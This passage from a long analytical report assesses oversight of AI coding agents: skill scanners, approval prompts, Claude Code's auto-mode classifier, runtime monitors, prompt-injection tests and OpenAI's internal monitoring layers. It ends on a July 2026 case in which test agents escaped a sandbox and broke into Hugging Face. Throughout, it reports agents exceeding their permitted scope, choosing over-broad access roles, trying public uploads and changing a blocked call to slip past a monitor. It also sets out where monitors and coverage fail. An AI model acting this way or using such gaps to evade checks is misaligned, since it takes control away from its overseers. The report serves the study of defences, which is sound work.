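| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* | SkillFortify | 7.4% | 0% |
| Yang and colleagues | skill-vetter, the best overall | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Yang and colleagues | Cisco's, with a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco's, default settings | 9% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco's, with a language model | 15% | 67% |
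| Wang and colleagues | Best text classifier, on unfamiliar collections | 4.4% | 62.4% |

The error rates differ partly because the tests used different harmless skills. SkillFortify's developers generated theirs to contain nothing malicious, and they concede that real skills, which routinely run programs and connect to the network, would be a harder test. The tests also had different rules for raising an alarm. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked by Cisco's scanner only if it had a finding of high or critical severity. In the other test, a single alert was enough under the default settings. A company that sees a supplier quote one of these error rates therefore knows little about how the scanner will perform on the company's own skills.

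Yang and colleagues also examined why the scanners failed. Many false alarms came from sensitive operations, such as reading a password, that the skill needed for its stated purpose. Better detection rules would not fix some of the misses, because the scanner had already found the malicious behaviour but then rated it too mild to block or dismissed it in a later check.

Malicious skills are rare, which makes false alarms more of a problem for hubs. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If skill-vetter's error rates held for that set, it would catch 146 of them and flag about 6,200 harmless skills, so only about one alarm in 43 would be real. A company that installs 20 skills would see only about one false alarm and could settle it with a single inspection before installation, whereas a false alarm from an approval prompt or an inline monitor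 can recur on every run.

### Auditing the agent's own code

The software that runs the agent can also have flaws. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 446 published security flaws in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to its shell, files and stored passwords. They wrote new detection rules from the 229 earlier flaws and tested them on the 217 later ones.

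With their standard rules, two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, found 21.7% and 13.8% of the later flaws, respectively. With the agent-specific rules added, they found 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since an alert anywhere in a file that the repair later changed counted as a detection.

The new rules also raised many false alerts. On the current OpenClaw code, they raised about 3,500 alerts in one scanner and 3,800 in the other. The researchers checked 25 from each, and 44 of the 50 were false. All six real alerts came from narrow rules. The rules that raised the most alerts produced no real ones in the sample, so the share of real alerts in the full lists may be lower than in the sample.

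Some flaws remained hard to find because the code looked normal. For example, a scanner can't detect that a list of forbidden destinations lacks an entry unless somebody has specified what the list should contain. A human reviewer who knows the company's policy could specify this, which is a reason to keep people involved in static review even if they are poor at approving commands.

### What should replace weak approval

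Anthropic concludes that a classifier should take over most approvals, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constantly asking people to approve actions does not work. But he points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to tools or data that could cause harm.

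Some researchers would improve the approval prompts instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. On this view, the 13.6% measures a poor form of review, and the classifier should be compared with a good one.

This objection is weaker against Anthropic's experiment than it might seem. The commands there were clearly dangerous as displayed, so the testers' main problem was probably inattention rather than missing information. Asking for approval less often might help with attention, but only if the remaining requests are the right ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached that conclusion using a simulation that assumed the effect of fatigue rather than measuring it. Choosing the right requests is a job for a classifier or a set of rules.

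The better prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested include a statement of consequences, which requires software that keeps a provenance record. An organisation that wants prompts like these therefore has to build much of a runtime monitor first. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would get no useful statement about the rest.

Sandboxes and narrow permissions work without anyone having to recognise a dangerous command. Developers seem to want such limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. However, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that a sandbox protects only if somebody has configured it correctly. The billing agent must also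 be able to change accounts and email customers, so something still has to judge those actions.

None of these experiments compared a classifier with a few well-designed prompts inside a tight sandbox, so the dispute remains open. Anthropic's result supports replacing routine prompts with a classifier that has performed well in tests, but not switching the prompts off before such a classifier is running, because even tired users refuse some dangerous commands. A long record of approvals also doesn't show that users would be content without the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may keep clicking "allow" out of fatigue or pressure to deliver.

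## Experiments on runtime monitors

Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In other tests, its results range from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to a miss rate of 81%. Much of the difference comes from which calls the monitor checks and what information it has about them.

### How auto mode handles a call

Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, gives a fixed order of steps. The first step that applies to a call decides what happens to it:

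1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule brings up a prompt. There are exceptions, such as writes to protected files that hold the agent's own settings, which go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches.
2. Reads and edits in the working folder skip the classifier, apart from edits to protected files. The first read outside that folder brings up a prompt.
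3. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including messages to other agents. If it blocks a call, the agent usually receives only the name of the rule.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls, and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the results of the tool calls, which a separate program scans so it can warn the agent about anything suspicious. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks for such work and reports to the classifier whether there is any.

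By default, the classifier blocks sending sensitive data outside, running downloaded code, deploying to production and deleting cloud storage in bulk. It also blocks several forms of privilege escalation, such as granting permissions or using the host machine's own credentials. A user can lift many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, the user must name the branch. Anthropic puts exfiltration in a stricter category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

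Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying. The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks a call. During a long run, the software may shorten the conversation and drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action. Unattended runs no longer end when they reach these limits. The agent skips the blocked action and keeps working, so nobody may check why the classifier kept blocking actions. If the classifier returns no decision, the software blocks the call.

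### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data exfiltration, other safety threats and a broad range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got through, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving auto mode's classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

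The attacks Anthropic had not seen are the better test, because it could have fixed the others one by one. If the old miss rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the new one would be about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks there were or whether false alarms rose.

Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried prompt injection on live agents. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

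| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with an automated check | Attacks that succeeded without permission checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even with the checks off. If the 0.09% success rate covers 720 attempts on each of the three models tested, that is two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would restrain an agent that an attacker had already deceived. The Codex result is better evidence about monitoring because successes fell from 137 in 720 to 42, although the two Codex modes may differ in more than the check.

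The true success rate could still be above zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, a rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and repeats of one scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario only once, the result makes only a rate above about 4% unlikely. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the models in the test or auto mode itself.

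In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 exfiltration attempts that Anthropic had generated, compared with 17% of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its permission. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

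### Vague requests and the 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of mistake with AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files and code branches. Some requests name the exact target, while others say only that a stale job "could use attention". For each request, an answer key lists the targets that the agent may change, and the test environment also contains similar targets that the agent must leave alone.

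The agents attempted 253 changes under auto mode. A language model compared each change with the answer key and agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled changes.

| Changes | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

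The file edits account for part of the 81%. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files as ordinary files in the project folder. Agents that could not find the usual command edited those lists directly. Letting file edits through is sensible for source code, but less so for a file that controls live jobs. An organisation that keeps such records in a database would have fewer unchecked changes of this kind.

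Even among the changes the classifier checked, the miss rate was about four times Anthropic's 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload, since Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while the benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode had little practical benefit on the benchmark, where agents completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with it and 38 with no permission checks.

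The answer key is also open to dispute. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. It found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A person approving that deletion could not have known the rule from the request either.

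Many of the benchmark's misses are still real failures by Anthropic's standard. The company instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. One of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block is an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the closest name.

### What has changed since April 2026

Ji and colleagues tested the April 2026 version of auto mode with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode was then a research preview, and Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. The classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6 at first and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The classifier's current rules specifically cover commands on a shared computing cluster that affect other users' jobs. Ordinary edits in the working folder still skip the classifier.

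In the new runs by Yang and colleagues, which used Claude Code version 2.1.311, the classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). These figures cover only calls that reached the classifier, so they should be compared with the earlier 70.3%, not 81%. With only 24 forbidden actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 35% to 72%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 and then 16, so there is no clear evidence that it has improved at this kind of judgement.

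The agent itself may have improved more. On the same 128 tasks, it sent the classifier 24 forbidden actions, compared with 91 in April, although the two studies labelled actions somewhat differently. Agents in general still tend to guess when instructions are vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on operations tasks of varying vagueness and found that they overstepped at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

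Yang and colleagues then added to each request one sentence stating the permitted scope. For a file clean-up, the sentence might limit deletion to files in the development environment that belong to a particular person and component. They ran each product's checker on the same recorded actions with and without the extra sentence.

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
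|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas adjusting a classifier's strictness usually reduces one and increases the other. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so the improvement would probably be smaller for real users, who don't have one.

Stronger models did not help in the same way. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, replacing Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 of 24 to 1, but Opus 5.5 had refused to answer every request that reached the slower second pass, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

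Giving the checker the results of earlier calls helped only once the scope was clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so the checker needs an earlier result to identify whose job it is. In a separate comparison across nine models, checkers that were given the scope missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations without the results and 4% with them. Anthropic's choice to withhold results, which protects against prompt injection, therefore makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

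A written scope is a form of pre-execution review because somebody decides before the run what the agent may touch. An organisation that replaces its prompts with a classifier still needs people to make that decision, and these experiments suggest that the classifier performs poorly without it.

### Monitors that follow several steps

Auto mode mostly checks one call at a time against the user's request. Researchers have tried to catch harm that builds up over a sequence of calls, using monitors that apply rules based on earlier steps and track where data came from.

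Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks through such a monitor. AgentDojo contains prompt-injection attacks on agents that do banking, travel, messaging and office work. STAC contains 483 sequences of calls that look harmless individually and end in a harmful one. The monitor's five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, switched off a protection, made a payment, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

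| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

These rules could rarely use a run's history because no AgentDojo run contains an approval. The user gives only one instruction, at the start. The monitor therefore flagged every payment and every outgoing message, and a keyword list would have performed as well. In banking, it caught 97% of successful attacks but also flagged 79% of harmless runs. Approvals are more common in recordings of ordinary work. In another benchmark, where agents must confirm changes with customers, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs.

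Rules that used more of the record were more selective. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. This cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The harmless sample had only 25 runs, but a larger set from other models showed the same reduction in false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE, their monitor of authority and data provenance, with live agents. Twelve of their scenarios involved business tools such as refunds and mailboxes. The agent made the call that the attacker wanted, or one that looked like it, in two of the 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block calls, and in all 12 on a platform where it could only record them. The platforms also differed in other ways, and one set of instructions reached the agent on only one of them, which weakens the comparison.

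One of the two calls was harmless because the agent was doing what the user had asked. In the other case, AGATE blocked an attempt to delete emails permanently, and the agent then changed the details of its call and got past the monitor. The deletion was simulated, but the case shows that an agent may still carry out an action after a monitor has blocked it once.

AGATE's strictness also depended on what people had allowed beforehand. With 22 tools broadly allowed, it denied five calls for lack of authority. With no tools allowed in advance, it denied 11, including a refund that relied on a forged approval. Zhang and colleagues report these denials rather than a detection rate, and denials can include harmless calls, such as the eight that AGATE denied in file-processing work.

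### Exfiltration and privilege escalation

The closest comparison for exfiltration is between Anthropic's synthetic test and a rule from Kekatos and colleagues that flags emails to people outside the user's directory. AmPermBench measures one form of privilege escalation, in which an agent uses its existing access on something the task did not cover. It does not test whether a monitor would detect an agent acquiring a new password or role.

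| Harm | Monitor and test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts | 5.7% | 0.4% of calls, on separate ordinary traffic |
| Exfiltration | Email rule, AgentDojo office tasks | 60.8% | 10.9% of runs |
| Privilege escalation | Auto mode, AmPermBench, April 2026 | 70.3% | 31.9% of checked changes |
| Privilege escalation | Auto mode, AmPermBench tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% of checked actions |

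The email rule's miss rate is measured over all successful attacks on the office tasks, including those that sent no email, so it understates how well the rule catches exfiltration. None of the five general rules covers an agent gaining new access. AGATE has no comparable detection rate for either harm, and its example of a password leaking through a public internet address record comes from runs without the monitor.

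In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) provide test cases for both harms, but they measured agents rather than monitors. They planted risks in 328 office tasks and ran each task with 20 combinations of model and agent software, adding no defences of their own. The agents did something unsafe, or tried to, in 4,461 of 6,560 runs (68.0%). In 97% of those unsafe runs, the agents also produced the work the user had asked for. A company that investigates only failed tasks would therefore miss nearly all of this behaviour.

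The expense and delay of monitoring are harder to compare. Auto mode adds a model request and a short wait to each call it checks. Anthropic absorbs the charge on its main subscription plans, but some business customers pay for the extra use. AGATE's checks don't use a language model, so they avoid that expense. With either monitor, blocked work may be a bigger burden than the computing, because the agent has to find another approach or wait for a person.

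### Limits of benchmark results

The replay by Kekatos and colleagues used recordings in which the agent carried on as if no monitor existed. Apollo also inserted its attacks into existing records. A live agent that meets a block may give up, ask the user or try something else, as the agent in the mailbox case did. A replay can therefore overrate a monitor if the agent would have found a way round the block, or underrate it if an early alarm would have ended the attack. It also can't show how much a false alarm disrupts a harmless run, which may still finish after one blocked call.

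When Yang and colleagues replayed fixed actions with the scope stated, the three products still missed between 8% and 26% of the forbidden ones. When they let the agents start again with the same statement, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The extra sentence had changed what the agents tried to do, which only a live test could reveal. But because these live runs contained no forbidden actions, they could not measure the monitors' miss rates.

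Test results can depend more on the choice of harmful actions than on the choice of monitor. Suppose auto mode checked every call in the hypothetical week, 20 of them harmful and 10,000 harmless. It would miss about one of the harmful calls if these resembled Anthropic's synthetic exfiltration attempts, three if they resembled its real cases of agents going too far, and 14 if they resembled the April AmPermBench actions. It would raise about 40 false alarms at the rate for ordinary traffic and about 3,200 at the AmPermBench rate. An organisation can't choose between these estimates without examples from its own work.

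A classifier's miss rate also doesn't cover actions that never reach it. In the April test, 51 of the 142 harmful changes were file edits that auto mode did not check, so even a perfect classifier would have let 36% of the harmful changes through. If the billing company kept its tax codes in a project file instead of a database, the agent could change all 4,000 without a check. The company could find this gap without staging attacks, by counting how many of the agent's changes appear in the classifier's log.

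## What deployed agents show about the change in oversight

Before Anthropic replaced Claude Code's approval prompts with auto mode, many users had reduced the prompts themselves by changing settings and writing standing permissions. Often, no monitor was in place to check the actions they no longer reviewed.

### How users treat the prompts

Anthropic published these usage figures in August 2026:

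| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks bypassed | 25% |
| Active command-line users who have written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

A plan is the agent's outline of the work it proposes. Anthropic thinks the contrast between plans and prompts suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex.

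The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are inattentive. In the hypothetical week of 10,020 tool calls, 20 of them harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. Which 3% users refuse matters more, and Anthropic doesn't report that. Users clearly do read plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as the design of a new feature. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because testers should always have refused its dangerous prompt.

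The allow-rules show more directly that review is shrinking. Anthropic found that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so the second kind of rule permits nearly as much as the first. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

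In the quarter of sessions that start with checks bypassed, users have already removed review before execution. Auto mode would add a check to those sessions, but the new default doesn't apply to them automatically. Anthropic only offered some of those users a one-time choice to switch. Most of the people it switched without asking still had permission prompts.

### Better supervision or habit

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed.

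| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching the work and intervening when it goes wrong instead of approving each step. New users who approve every action have less need to interrupt.

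People's stated reasons for interrupting the agent, as classified by an AI model, support only part of this. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In other cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), the user already had enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%), or the requirements had changed (5%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, and the list omits about a third of interruptions. But most of the listed reasons concern the progress of the work, and a user who notices that the agent is stuck may still overlook a command that sends a file to the wrong place.

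Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code then showed approval prompts to all new users by default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts and eventually changed the setting. The most experienced group is also unusual, because someone who signed up in September would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared in February.

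Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A count per session isn't directly comparable with a share of turns, and the staff may have had less to correct. Still, greater trust does not always lead people to intervene more often.

The study is therefore good evidence that users replace approvals with interruptions, but weak evidence that interruptions catch rare harms. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, few people who were busy with a task noticed their agent was compromised. Interruptions also usually come after some actions have taken effect.

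Agents become harder to watch as they work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. By August, Anthropic reported that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the earlier default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, described leaving an agent to work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

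The February study found a similar pattern in software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified them as having human involvement.

Only 0.8% of calls in that software appeared irreversible. That would be about 80 calls in the hypothetical week, few enough for a person to read properly. According to Anthropic, some users of auto mode already check certain kinds of work themselves and leave the rest to it. The Nuro engineer uses it for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages. An engineer at Gusto,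 which makes business software, goes back to checking each call when the agent works on production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Anthropic chose these people for an article promoting auto mode, so they may not be typical.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data with it. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

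Anthropic found harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so the comparison was not randomised, and users' choices about when to use it may explain some of the gap. The Gusto engineer, for example, switches out of auto mode for production work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for harm of severity 7 or above, and auto mode looks safer than it is. This explains the gap at lower severities less well.

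The percentages also describe flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily, perhaps because they are longer or because blocked attempts look alarming. The extra harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage. In this invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
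| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Selection could also make auto mode look worse than it is. People may give it longer and more ambitious tasks, and a session with 500 actions has more chances to go wrong than one with 50. Some users previously bypassed checks altogether, and they may take more risks than people who keep permission prompts on.

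"Manual approval" is a loose description because half of command-line users have allow-rules, so some of the harmful commands in those sessions may have run without a prompt. The comparison is still relevant to Anthropic's choice of default, which depends on how people use prompts in practice. But it is weak evidence about a company whose staff have no allow-rules and read each request.

The grading also adds some uncertainty. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested how well AI models found misconduct in agent records that people had already labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tests and around 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities. Catching more meant raising more false alarms. They consider such auditors useful for estimating how common misconduct is, which is how Anthropic used its grader, but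 not for finding nearly every case.

False alarms matter when harm is rare, even if a grader is used only to estimate how often harm occurs. A grader that wrongly flagged 5% of sessions without serious harm would report a higher rate than the 2.4% Anthropic found in auto mode. Anthropic's grader must have had a lower false-alarm rate, and it probably missed more real cases as a result. If its error rates were the same for auto and manual sessions, the errors would shrink the gap between them rather than create it. If the error rates differed, they could distort the result in either direction. For example, a grader that treated a click on "approve" as an explicit request would miss harm in manual sessions.

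Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap this size with 200 sessions in each group, but would be very unlikely to with 1,000. The August change of default offers a better comparison. Users who had never chosen a mode were switched on a date they did not pick, so Anthropic could compare harm across all their sessions before and after the switch. This would remove most of the self-selection, although new models released around the same time could still affect the result.

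### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default. Anthropic describes three actions that it blocked inside the company:

1. **A public upload.** An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.
2. **A mass deletion.** During a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors.
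3. **An over-broad access role.** A user asked for read-only access to billing information. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In each case the agent then found a safer approach or asked the user. No attacker appears in any of the accounts. In the first case, the agent was looking for another way to finish its task, and in the third it chose far more access than the task needed.

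Comparing each proposed action with the task was enough to reveal the danger, so a monitor did not need to follow a long chain of calls. The destination was public, the deletion covered far too much, and the role did not match the request. Timing mattered more, because if a monitor had checked the actions only afterward, the report would already have been online and the training jobs would already have stopped.

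Review could also have prevented some of this. If the third agent's own account had been unable to grant administrative roles, its attempt would have failed whatever the monitor decided. A permission for the second case would be harder to write in advance, because stopping processes is a normal part of running a cluster.

These examples show what auto mode can catch, but not how often it does. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmful actions auto mode stopped or missed among its staff. The Gusto team found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but mistaken blocks alone could produce a similar figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's March test, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The team would have to read the blocks to tell useful ones from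 mistakes.

### OpenAI's monitoring from March to October

OpenAI first monitored its own agents by reviewing each session after it ended. Tarre (2026) reported in March, in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, that an AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checked the sessions for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intentions or company rules and passed suspicious cases to people. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the monitor could read the agent's internal reasoning as well as its tool calls.

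Over five months, the system examined tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to Tarre. That is at most about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. OpenAI said the misconduct included attempts to upload files to the public internet and to get around restrictions, but no sabotage. These counts cover only what the monitor detected, so they don't measure how common misconduct was.

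A long-running model then exposed the limits of judging actions separately. OpenAI paused internal access to it and built a monitor that follows the whole run while it is under way. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the test. OpenAI restored limited access only after this test.

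By October, after an intrusion in July involving its agents had led it to widen monitoring, OpenAI had several automated layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets them out in this order:

- **Layer 0: activation probes.** A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it works, rather than the text it produces.
- **Layer 1: a model-based reviewer.** An AI model assesses the agent's behaviour.
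- **Layer 2: an investigative agent.** An agent looks into possible misconduct.
- **Layer 3: automated investigation.** Further investigation takes place without a person.
- **Human response.** People decide what to do and can intervene.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | One AI reviewer | Probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation |
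| Timing | After the session ends | Meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates |
| Activity covered | Internal coding agents | Also all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Including it matters because a model can act on real systems during this training, before deployment.

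Adding monitoring layers can increase misses if each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, because a harmful action then reaches a person only when every layer flags it. Three such layers that each missed 10% would together miss about 27%. If all three checked everything independently and any one could raise an alarm, they would miss only 0.1%, but their false alarms would add up. In practice, an action missed by one layer is more likely to be missed by the others, so the benefit would be smaller.

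OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers look for weaknesses. Recorded incidents can show whether the monitor recognises known failures. Audits can uncover unfamiliar ones, but rare misconduct is hard to find by sampling. If one run in 20,000 contained misconduct, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of containing none. OpenAI also still runs tests before deployment. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists them alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

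*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a closer examination of coverage by two outside researchers, one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent three weeks studying the system as it stood on 21 July, with access to OpenAI's code, and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found weaknesses in the monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed them in its production safeguards.

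In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through an internal programming interface, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions. The figures don't necessarily conflict, since the March figure covered only coding, where coverage was still high in July.

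The lower coverage elsewhere would matter even with a good monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions it checks would flag about 89% of all harmful actions at Codex's level of coverage, but only about 68% if it checked three-quarters of the traffic.

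## Case reports of agents run with and without monitoring

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was relying on isolation its engineers had set up in advance, and no monitor tracked the agents' actions or reasoning. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

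### Isolation with no monitor behind it

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet, and many agents shared one login for it. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

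This isolation was a form of pre-execution review, and it failed in stages over two months:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
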